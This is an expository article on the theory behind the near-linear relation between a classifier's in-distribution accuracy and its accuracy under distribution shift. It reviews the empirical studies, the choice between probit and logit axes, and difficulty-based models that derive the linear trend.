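# Why accuracy on a shifted test set is a nearly linear function of accuracy on the original one: the theoretical explanations

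## The linear trend and what a theory of it must explain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, the training data, and then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test examples not used in the fitting. In the standard procedure, both sets come from the same probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, the training distribution D. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples from D. In use, though, a classifier is often applied to data from a second distribution, D′, because a hospital has changed how it stains tissue samples, for example, or a wildlife camera has been installed in a different forest. The change from D to D′ is a distribution shift. Shifted accuracy, which much of the literature calls out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy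 on examples from D′.

To see how the two accuracies relate, researchers take many models trained on the same data, score each on both test sets, and plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. For many shifts, the points fall close to a straight line below the diagonal, a pattern called the linear trend or "accuracy on the line". The points would lie on the diagonal if the shift were harmless, and would form a cloud if it hurt different models in different ways.

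### The rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found the linear trend in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* while testing whether rising scores on public test sets reflected adaptation to those particular images. Researchers had reason to suspect this, because they had been tuning image classifiers against the same test sets for close to ten years. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, which its makers had picked from a much larger pool sorted by search keyword. Recht and colleagues drew about 2,000 new images from that pool, matching the original mix of keywords and following the original labelling instructions. All 30 models they tried were less accurate on the new images. Widely used networks fell from about 93% on the old test set to about 85% on the new one. But the order of the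 models hardly changed, and a straight line with a slope of 1.62 described the relation between old and new scores well.

A larger study followed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, for which they gathered 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers to check them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The fitted lines, in percent, were

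- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with 95% confidence intervals for the slopes of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. To see how closely such a line can track a single model, take a 110-layer residual network (a common design for image classifiers) that scored 93.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test. The formula gives 85.3% for the new test, and the network scored 85.2%.

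The slopes were evidence against the suspicion that had prompted the work, which was that later models owed their gains to adaptation to the old test images. Such gains should have shrunk on new images, but each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test was associated with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. As Recht and colleagues acknowledged, this argument does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new test by the same amount. Whether better models are also more robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. In the 2018 data, the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, which multiplied its errors by 2.4. An older random-features model lost more points, falling from 85.6% to 73.1%, but its errors grew only by a factor of 1.9.

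The difficulty of the new ImageNet images depended on how they were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as a member of its class. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, with average frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Relative to the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively, and all three sets gave a good linear fit. Changing which correctly labelled images were included was therefore enough to move the line from below the diagonal to above it.

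Later work has reduced the unexplained part of the ImageNet drop. Selection frequencies are noisy estimates, so two sets of images matched on them can still differ in their true frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, re-measured the frequencies and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. *Re-assessing ImageNet* (2024) suggests that part of the drop may also come from photographs with several valid labels, of which the benchmark accepts only one. Both explanations concern how far the line sits below the diagonal, not why the points fall on a line.

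### Measuring the line and departures from it

The fitted line is y = ux + v, where x is a model's in-distribution accuracy and y its shifted accuracy, each on the scale used in the plot. The slope u is the change in y per unit of x, and the intercept v is the line's height at x = 0. A model's residual is its vertical distance from the line, positive if the model lies above it. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of y from its mean, so it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. The typical residual is √(1 − R²) times the spread of y, so even an R² of 0.88 leaves residuals about a third as large as the spread between models.

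A few very poor models can also push R² up even when the rest show no strong linear relation. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict shifted accuracy, includes such a case.

Once a line exists, it can serve as a baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked how to compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but it also loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Their answer was effective robustness:

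ρ(f) = acc_D′(f) − β(acc_D(f))

Here f is the model, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line fitted to ordinary reference models predicts for an in-distribution accuracy of x. Effective robustness is thus the model's residual from that line in percentage points, and the model need not be one of those used to fit it. Among 204 ImageNet models, almost none of the techniques meant to improve robustness moved a model far from the line on new photographic test sets. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, which gained about 1 to 2 points.

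Taori and colleagues also found a shift for which the line breaks into two pieces. The test set, ImageNet-A, contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Accuracy on it stays close to chance for models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on the original test set, then rises steeply as original accuracy increases further. The bend results from choosing the images by one model's errors.

### The evidence of 2021

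The study that most later theory takes as its target is by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of distributions they trained a set of models on samples from D, varying the type of model, its settings, the training algorithm and the amount of data, and scored every model on test sets from D and D′. The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models and more than 100,000 evaluations. They plotted the results on probit axes, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A selection of the fits:

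| Training data | Shifted test data | What changes | R² (probit axes) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | the test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | same classes, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog over the test images | 0.990 | 790 |
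| FMoW (satellite images) | FMoW, later years | time, and accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | YCB-Objects, altered | lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | iWildCam, new cameras | camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |

The figure in the last row is for models first trained on ImageNet. For the 63 models trained on the wildlife photographs alone, R² was only 0.536. By the square-root rule, those models' residuals are about two thirds as large as their spread in shifted accuracy, which is a weak linear fit. The rows above fit a line much more closely. At an R² of 0.997, the residuals are roughly a twentieth of the spread.

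Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to its first rebuilt test set, a straight line on probit axes gives shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for every model trained by minimising average loss on the training data. They said their experiments support this hypothesis, but left open which pairs of distributions satisfy it.

### Later checks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find the same correlation on whole benchmarks, though it is seldom as tight as the best fits in the table. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures image classifiers under gradually increasing visual disturbances. Larger models held up better, but the advantage disappeared after correcting for in-distribution accuracy, and in one model family it turned slightly negative (a partial correlation of −0.36). Researchers on language models now treat the relation as a nuisance to remove. *Do Generalisation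 Results Generalise?* (2025) regresses out in-domain performance before comparing scores on different shifted test sets, because the comparison would otherwise mostly reflect that performance. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading shifted datasets and finds that most still show the trend. It concludes that these datasets contain no harmful change in the shortcuts that models learn.

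The most serious qualification comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. With up to 4,200 models per dataset, they found correlations of 0.89 (R² = 0.79) for wildlife photographs from a new location and 0.86 (R² = 0.74) for chest X-rays from a new hospital system. They then searched the shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. For the X-rays, they found a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the test set, with a correlation of −0.60.

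A search of this kind will find some pattern by chance in any sufficiently noisy table of results, so the team selected subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and on one benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal held only 250 of 3,929 images. The X-ray result is therefore hard to attribute to chance. It means that the line for a whole test set can average over groups of examples that behave quite differently, so a theory that fits the average may still be wrong about the groups.

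In other studies, whether the linear trend holds depends on the type of shift or the measure of performance. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) discusses a large study that found a linear trend on only some of its datasets. A rising line was one of four typical patterns and usually appeared under mild shifts. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images but a weak predictor when the classes changed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports no strong correlation for accuracy on the worst-performing group when the mix of data sources shifts. That result comes from five runs with different random seeds, and such runs may differ too little in in-distribution accuracy to reveal a trend.

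### Why the classical bounds do not give a line

Theorists had studied distribution shift long before anyone drew these plots. Their standard results in domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one distribution to another, take the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the two distributions. With total variation distance the proof takes one step. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event. "The model f answers correctly" is such an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than d. Later bounds, beginning with work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2006, replace total variation with a divergence that registers only the differences a given family of classifiers can detect, which makes the bound tighter without altering its form.

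On the scatter plot, the inequality confines models to a band extending d above and below the diagonal. On CIFAR-10, the random-features model lost 12.5 points on the new test set, so, sampling error aside, d must be at least 0.125. For a wide residual network with an original accuracy of 95.9%, the bound then permits any new accuracy from 83.4% to 100%. The inequality does not predict the network's actual score of 89.7%, or even that the better of two models will stay ahead on the new test set.

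A smaller d does not help, because the band then narrows toward the diagonal, where there is no drop to explain. Miller and colleagues observed that shifted accuracy is highly predictable from in-distribution accuracy and also clearly different from it. Bounds of this kind cannot imply both. The inequality has to hold for every classifier, including one whose errors fall exactly where D′ puts extra weight. Deriving a linear trend requires a further assumption, either about what the shift does or about what trained models have in common.

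### The facts to explain

A theory needs some such assumption because the trend is not mathematically necessary. If we replace the answers of any model on the line with random guesses on a fraction of inputs, then increasing that fraction moves its pair of accuracies towards chance level along a straight line on ordinary percentage axes. That path is a curve on probit axes, and Miller and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 the resulting models lie above the trend. A theory therefore has to cover the models that people train without covering every model that someone could construct.

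Many kinds of trained model follow the linear trend. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and kernel machines fall on the same line as modern neural networks, so it is hard to attribute the line to anything specific to deep learning. Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every pass through the training data, changed model size and regularisation, and trained on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the training set. In each case the models moved along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99. An explanation that holds only for fully trained models, or only with unlimited data, would not cover most of these models.

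The line is also straighter on probit or logit axes than on percentage axes. The linear ImageNet formula of Recht and colleagues fits poorly at low accuracies. For a pre-deep-learning model with an original accuracy of 35.1%, it predicts 18.8% on the new test set, but the model scored 24.1%. A satisfactory theory should derive the transformed axes from its assumptions instead of taking them from the plots.

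Changing the source of the training data has a different effect from changing the amount. Models pretrained on another dataset sometimes stay on the line and sometimes leave it, as they do on the wildlife photographs.

Some shifts show no linear trend, even though they look ordinary. Adding fog to CIFAR-10 images gives a linear fit with an R² of 0.990, but adding random pixel noise to the same images gives one of the worst fits in the benchmark. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals range from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new hospital.

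## What probit and logit axes do

The probit and the logit each turn an accuracy p between 0 and 1 into a number that can lie anywhere on the real line:

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z, and the probit is its inverse, Φ⁻¹. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28 because 90% of the standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A model with 0.90 accuracy gives nine right answers for each wrong one, so its logit is log 9, or 2.20.

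| Accuracy | Probit | Logit | Logit ÷ probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 (limit) |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |

Both functions stretch the ends of the scale. In probit units, the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is more than three times as long as the step from 0.70 to 0.80. The last column changes little up to 0.90, so over that range a logit plot is close to a probit plot with both axes enlarged by the same factor. Enlarging both axes equally doesn't change a trend's slope or whether it is straight.

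On plain axes, no straight line except the diagonal can describe every possible accuracy, because it either leaves the range from 0 to 1 or misses one of the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The CIFAR-10 line of Recht and colleagues, which has a slope of 1.69, reaches zero at an original accuracy of 43% and predicts −56% for a model that guesses at random among the ten classes. A line on probit axes with positive slope u and intercept v corresponds to the curve y = Φ(uΦ⁻¹(x) + v) on plain axes, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stays between 0 and 1. Miller and colleagues justify the transformation on the grounds that a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a bounded range.

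The choice of axes also changes what the slope means. On plain axes, a curve that lies below the diagonal and ends at (1, 1) must rise more steeply than the diagonal near its end, so a slope above 1 among accurate models is partly due to geometry. In the full CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, the least accurate model scored 83.3% on the original test set and 67.9% on the new one, and the most accurate scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The line through those two models has a slope of 1.83 on plain axes, 1.04 on probit axes and 0.92 on logit axes.

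In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found the same dependence outside image classification. They used new passages from four sources to test over 100 systems that answer questions about a passage of text. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| New passages from | Slope, plain | Slope, probit | R², plain | R², probit |
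|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Three of the four slopes exceed 1 on plain axes, but none does on probit axes. The probit scale improves the fit on the two sources where scores fell most, makes no difference on Wikipedia and fits slightly worse on the New York Times.

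### How much the better fit can decide

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared three fits for 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83% on the original test set. They left out a 67th model that disturbed another of their measurements, though it also lies close to the trend.

| Fit | R² | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
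| One line, plain axes | 0.988 | 0.044 |
| One line, probit axes | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| Two-piece line, plain axes | 0.997 | not given |

These numbers are enough to reject the single plain line. Each accuracy on the new ImageNet test set has a 95% confidence interval of at most about ±1 point, and a residual of 4.4 points is far outside it. But we can't choose between the probit line and the two-piece line from these numbers, because their R² values differ by only 0.0004 before rounding and the probit residuals are already about as small as the sampling error. The two-piece line uses more free parameters, and it changes direction at the sixth least accurate model, so a handful of weak models determine one of its pieces. Mania and Sra, whose theory bounds how far similar models can deviate from a plain line, suggest that the good probit fit may be "fortuitous".

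Logit axes give as good a linear fit as probit axes. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 on untransformed axes for both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, and an R² that rounds to 1.0 on either probit or logit axes.

Extrapolation separates the scales more clearly. Take the line through two networks from the ImageNet results of Recht and colleagues, AlexNet (56.5% on the original test, 44.0% on the new one) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%), and read off its predictions at three other original accuracies:

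| Axes | At 35.1% | At 74.2% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.1% | 62.9% | 85.1% |
| Probit | 25.3% | 62.0% | 89.3% |
| Logit | 26.2% | 61.8% | 90.0% |
| Measured | 24.1% | 61.9% | – |

At accuracies between those of the two networks, all three predictions are within about a point of the measured value. At lower accuracies, the probit prediction is the closest and the plain line is 3 points too low. At higher accuracies, the plain line is 4 to 5 points below the other two predictions.

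The choice of axes affects effective robustness, which is a model's height above the line of reference models. If a new model scores 95% on the original test and 89% on the new one, its effective robustness is about +4 points by the plain line, −0.3 by the probit line and −1 by the logit line. Taori et al. and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fit their baselines on logit axes, while *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses probit axes.

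There is also a mathematical reason not to read much into one straight plot. Suppose shifted accuracy is a continuous, strictly increasing function g of in-distribution accuracy that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stays below the diagonal in between. Then some transformation h, applied to both axes, turns the trend into an exact line of slope 1:

h(g(x)) = h(x) − 1

One can construct h by picking any accuracy x₀, letting h rise continuously by 1 between g(x₀) and x₀, and using the equation to extend it in both directions. Since suitable axes exist for every such trend, a straight plot for one shift is weak evidence for a particular scale. The fact that the same scale works for many different shifts is stronger evidence.

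### The range of accuracies in the sample

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. If g″ is the curve's second derivative, the best straight line over an interval of width w misses the curve by roughly |g″|w²/16, so halving the interval cuts the error to about a quarter.

A straight line on probit axes with slope 1, lying 0.4 below the diagonal, becomes a curve on plain axes. Between original accuracies of 70% and 80%, the curve is about 0.2 percentage points from the straight line joining its endpoints, measured at the midpoint, which is too small a difference to detect with a test set of 10,000 images. Between 20% and 80%, the difference is 4.4 points. A study of modern networks with similar accuracies may therefore find that a straight line fits well on plain axes even if the underlying relation is curved.

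A wide range of accuracies also raises R² without making the predictions any better. Suppose the typical residual is 1 percentage point. If the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, R² is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If adding weak models raises the standard deviation to 15 points and the residuals stay the same size, R² becomes 1 − 1/225, or 0.996. R² values from studies with different ranges of models are therefore not directly comparable, and the residual in points is the safer measure.

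Weak models are still the best test of the scale, provided they aren't used to fit the line. In a test on ImageNet, Miller and colleagues fitted logit lines to standard neural networks only, then added low-accuracy methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and a linear model on shrunken images. The added models fell near the line on ImageNet-V2, on frames from one video collection, and on two test sets of sketches and other renditions. The line predicted their accuracy less well on three more test sets, including ObjectNet (household objects in unusual poses and settings).

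### Sampling error and chance level

Stretching the ends of the scale also stretches the noise there. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is 0.5 points at 50% and 0.1 points at 99%. In probit units, the standard error is 0.013 at 50% and 0.037 at 99%. An ordinary least-squares fit gives the noisiest points the same weight as the others.

A model that gets everything right or everything wrong has no finite position on a probit or logit scale. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, avoids this problem with a smoothed logit, which adds a small constant to the counts of passes and failures. Miller and colleagues dropped models below 10% accuracy from their satellite-image plots to remove noise.

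Small test sets add scatter, but they do not explain every loose fit. Taori and colleagues found an R² of only 0.83 on 2,530 video frames from one collection, and gave the set's size as one possible reason. But they found an R² of 0.95 on another collection with only 1,109 frames. Their other explanation, that the first collection's categories match ImageNet's poorly, fits this comparison better.

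Neither transformation accounts for chance accuracy, which also causes difficulty. Both put the bottom of the scale at an accuracy of 0, but a model that has learned nothing scores about 1/K on a balanced test with K classes. With ten classes, it should score 10% on both test sets. A probit line with slope 1 and a displacement of 0.4 predicts 4.6% for it after the shift, which is worse than guessing, so the trend has to depart from the line as accuracy falls toward chance. This matters little for ImageNet, where chance with 1,000 classes is 0.1%, far below the weakest model in these studies. With two classes, chance is 50%, so the lower half of the scale is of little use.

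One remedy is to measure accuracy from chance upward. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models scores with a logistic curve that levels off at a floor c. Inverting that curve gives, up to a shift and a rescaling, the adjusted logit

log((p − c)/(1 − p))

With c = 0.1, the adjustment moves the logit of an accuracy of 0.2 from −1.39 to −2.08, but moves the logit of 0.9 only from 2.20 to 2.08, so it mainly affects weak models. The adjusted logit is undefined when a model's measured accuracy is at or below chance, which can happen through sampling error alone.

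### Where the two scales part

The probit and the logit give clearly different predictions only when accuracy is close to perfect. Here ε is a model's error on the original distribution, and ε′ is its error on the shifted one.

On the logit scale, log((1 − ε)/ε) is close to −log ε when ε is small. A line with slope u and intercept v then gives

ε′ ≈ exp(−v) · ε^u

With slope 1, the ratio of the two errors settles at a constant.

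For the probit, let z be the transformed in-distribution accuracy. The upper tail of the normal distribution satisfies

ε = 1 − Φ(z) ≈ exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π))

so z is roughly √(2 log(1/ε)). The line moves z to uz + v, and the exponent becomes

−(uz + v)²/2 = −u²z²/2 − uvz − v²/2

The first term contributes ε^(u²), so the main exponent of ε is u², whereas on logit axes it is u. The second term contributes exp(−uvz). When v is negative, this factor keeps growing as ε shrinks, though more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the ratio of shifted to in-distribution error keeps growing even when the slope is 1.

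The next table uses a probit line with slope 1 and a displacement of 0.4, and a logit line with slope 1 that agrees with it at an in-distribution error of 10%.

| In-distribution error | Shifted error, probit line | Ratio | Shifted error, logit line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.0% | 1.5 | 47.3% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 18.9% | 1.9 | 18.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 3.6 | 0.21% | 2.1 |
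| 0.01% | 0.045% | 4.5 | 0.021% | 2.1 |

For a very accurate model, the choice of scale can therefore change the predicted number of failures by a factor of two. Checking which prediction is right takes a lot of data. At an in-distribution error of 0.01%, the probit line predicts an average of four or five errors on a shifted test set of 10,000 images and the logit line predicts two, so a few wrong labels would hide the difference.

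The CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues include accuracies high enough to hint at whether probit or logit axes fit better. For models with original errors of 16.7%, 6.5% and 1.6%, the probit displacement hardly changes, at 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45. The odds of an error grow by factors of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.9. These factors rise slightly, whereas a logit line of slope 1 would keep them equal. But the new test set is small, and the confidence interval for the best model allows any factor from 2.3 to 3.6. A logit line with a slope just below 1 would also fit.

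*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) examined 28 human accuracies on undistorted images, most of them close to 1. Three statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for the raw values (p-values from 0.001 to 0.021) but not for their logits (0.135 to 0.194). This supports transforming high accuracies before using methods that assume normality. However, the analysis does not compare the logit with the probit, and it concerns the spread of scores on one kind of test, not the relation between scores on two tests.

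Theoretical work so far does not single out one scale. Recht and colleagues derive an exactly straight line on probit axes from a model in which examples differ only in difficulty, but call their use of Φ "somewhat arbitrary" because other S-shaped functions would also be plausible.

### Curved trends between subpopulations

Some trends stay curved on either scale. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied shifts that change the proportions of groups of examples. Typically, a majority group supplies 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the shifted test set is split equally between them. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy. The points lay close to a single curve, which they called the "moon shape".

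Three of the datasets contain a spurious correlation. For example, most cats appear indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the background helps to predict the label in the majority group but is misleading in the minority group. On probit axes, the trend stayed curved for these datasets but became straight for the other three, where the minority group is merely rare.

A controlled experiment suggests that the correlation between group and label causes the stronger bend. Liang and colleagues kept the number of training images at 10,000 and the sizes of the two groups fixed, and varied only how strongly group membership predicted the label. The trend curved more as this correlation increased. The curve also appeared across different architectures and training times, and with three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift.

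The curved relationship between majority and minority accuracy also appears in the usual plot of shifted against in-distribution accuracy. In this set-up, in-distribution accuracy is 0.9 times the majority accuracy plus 0.1 times the minority accuracy, and shifted accuracy is the unweighted average of the two. On untransformed axes, these weighted sums keep straight lines straight and curves curved. Probit axes don't guarantee this, so two groups whose accuracies follow an exact probit line can produce a slightly bent trend when a test set mixes them.

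Under strong spurious correlations, Liang and colleagues also found stretches of the curve where minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises, before it turns upward. Neither the probit, the logit nor any other strictly increasing transformation can straighten such a trend, because they all preserve the order of the models on each axis, so the trend still falls and then rises.

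## A model in which examples differ only in difficulty

One simple explanation of the linear trend is that the shifted test set contains more hard examples, and that the same examples are hard for every classifier. A classifier's accuracy on one test set then determines its accuracy on the other. Recht and colleagues derived a straight line on linear axes in a 2018 paper by dividing examples into easy and hard ones, and a straight line on probit axes in a 2019 paper by giving each example its own degree of difficulty.

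### Easy and hard examples in different proportions

In the 2018 version, Recht and colleagues suppose that a classifier has an error rate of e on easy examples and κe on hard ones. The factor κ is greater than 1 and is the same for every classifier. The original test set has a share p₁ of easy examples and p₂ of hard ones, and the new test set has shares q₁ and q₂. Averaging over the two groups gives

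original error = p₁e + p₂κe = (p₁ + κp₂)e

new error = q₁e + q₂κe = (q₁ + κq₂)e

Only e depends on the classifier, and dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

new error = R × original error, where R = (q₁ + κq₂)/(p₁ + κp₂)

Accuracy is 1 minus error, so

new accuracy = R × original accuracy + (1 − R)

This is a straight line with slope R that passes through the point where both accuracies are 100%. (The last line of the published derivation leaves out the constant.) R is greater than 1 whenever the new test set has a larger share of hard examples than the original.

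Suppose κ is 5, and the share of hard examples rises from 25% to 50%. R is then 3/2. A classifier that gets 4% of easy examples wrong gets 20% of hard ones wrong, so its accuracy is 92% on the original test set and 88% on the new one. A weaker classifier with error rates of 8% and 40% scores 84% and 76%. The two classifiers differ by 8 points on the original test set and by 12 points on the new one.

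Test sets can differ in difficulty by accident. The new ImageNet test set was matched to the original on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image, but this was estimated from only about ten workers per image. If seven out of ten workers accept an image from a pool of mostly unclear photographs, its true frequency is probably below 70%, because the pool contains many unclear images that could reach seven by luck. Engstrom and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which the selection frequencies of the "matched" test set follow a mixture of the original distribution and the pool's. With the curves they use as an illustration, 29% of the mixture comes from the pool when there are ten workers per image, and 44% when there are five. When they repeated the matching on the real data with five workers, the average accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as this account predicts.

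The two-group model assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it makes error on the hard group proportional to error on the easy group. Error on each test set is a weighted average of these two errors, so the errors on two test sets with different proportions of hard examples must also be linearly related. The model also can't cover weak classifiers. With κ = 5, a classifier that gets 20% of the easy examples wrong gets every hard one wrong, and any higher e would put the hard-group error above 100%.

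The data also contradict the prediction that every classifier's errors grow by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found factors between 1.7 (AlexNet, whose error rose from 18.0% to 31.1%) and 3.1 (a network whose error rose from 3.4% to 10.5%). On ImageNet, the factor is about 1.2 for a pre-deep-learning model with 35.1% accuracy on the original test set and 1.6 for the most accurate network. Better classifiers tend to have larger factors, and the second version of the model allows for this.

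### Normally distributed difficulty

In the 2019 version, Recht and colleagues give each example a difficulty τ, which can be any real number, and each classifier a skill s. The chance that the classifier is right on the example is

Φ(s − τ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as before. A classifier has a 50% chance on examples whose difficulty equals its skill, an 84% chance on examples one unit easier, and a 16% chance on examples one unit harder. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so "chance" here is best read as the share of images of difficulty τ that it gets right.

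Difficulty τ in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over that distribution. We can compute this average without evaluating the integral directly by rewriting Φ as a probability.

**Step 1.** By definition, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − τ, or equivalently that τ + Z falls below s. Z stands for everything besides difficulty that affects whether this classifier gets the example right.

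When we average over examples, τ is also random and independent of Z, so accuracy is the probability that τ + Z falls below s.

**Step 3.** The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, with the means and the variances added. To see why, write τ as μ + σX, where X is standard normal, and plot pairs (X, Z) as points in a plane. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(−z²/2) = exp(−(x² + z²)/2)

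which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The cloud of points is therefore equally spread in every direction, and a point's position measured along any line through the centre is a standard normal variable. The quantity σX + Z is the position along the direction (σ, 1), multiplied by that vector's length, √(σ² + 1). So τ + Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation √(σ² + 1).

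**Step 4.** Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

On a probit axis, the classifier therefore sits at

z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

which is a linear function of its skill.

**Step 5.** The original test set has difficulty parameters μ₁ and σ₁, and the new one has μ₂ and σ₂. The classifier's skill is the same on both. Solving the first test set's equation for s gives s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1), and putting this into the second gives

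z₂ = u·z₁ + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

Skill no longer appears, and u and v depend only on the two test sets, so every classifier lies on the same probit line.

Psychometricians have long used the formula in step 4, which they call the normal-ogive model, to describe how people of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) applies it to language models that answer the same question several times. The paper also shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much difficulty varies. An accuracy of 50% implies only that skill equals the average difficulty. To find the variation, we also need the chance that two independent attempts at the same question both succeed. At 50% accuracy, this chance is 1/4 if all questions are equally hard and 1/3 if σ = 1. Most image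 classifiers don't produce independent attempts, so we can read u and v from a scatter plot of their accuracies, but not the means and variances behind them.

### A uniform increase in difficulty

The simplest shift makes every example harder by the same amount and leaves the spread of difficulty unchanged, so σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. The two square roots in u cancel, and the probit slope is exactly 1. Every classifier moves down by the same probit distance:

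δ = (μ₂ − μ₁)/√(σ² + 1)

With σ = 1, for example, an increase of 0.57 in difficulty gives a displacement of δ = 0.4. A classifier with 80% original accuracy has a probit of 0.84. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.44, which corresponds to 67% accuracy on the shifted set. For a classifier with 90% original accuracy, the probit falls from 1.28 to 0.88, which corresponds to 81%. The second classifier's lead grows from 10 points to 14, even though the shift makes the examples harder by the same amount for both.

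| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop in points | Slope on plain axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8% | 12.2 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 34.5% | 15.5 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 55.0% | 15.0 | 1.14 |
| 80% | 67.1% | 12.9 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 81.1% | 8.9 | 1.54 |
| 95% | 89.3% | 5.7 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 | 2.34 |

The slope in the last column is exp(δz − δ²/2), where z is the probit of the original accuracy. The slope exceeds 1 when z is greater than δ/2, which for δ = 0.4 means an original accuracy above 58%. The drop is largest at that accuracy, at almost 16 points.

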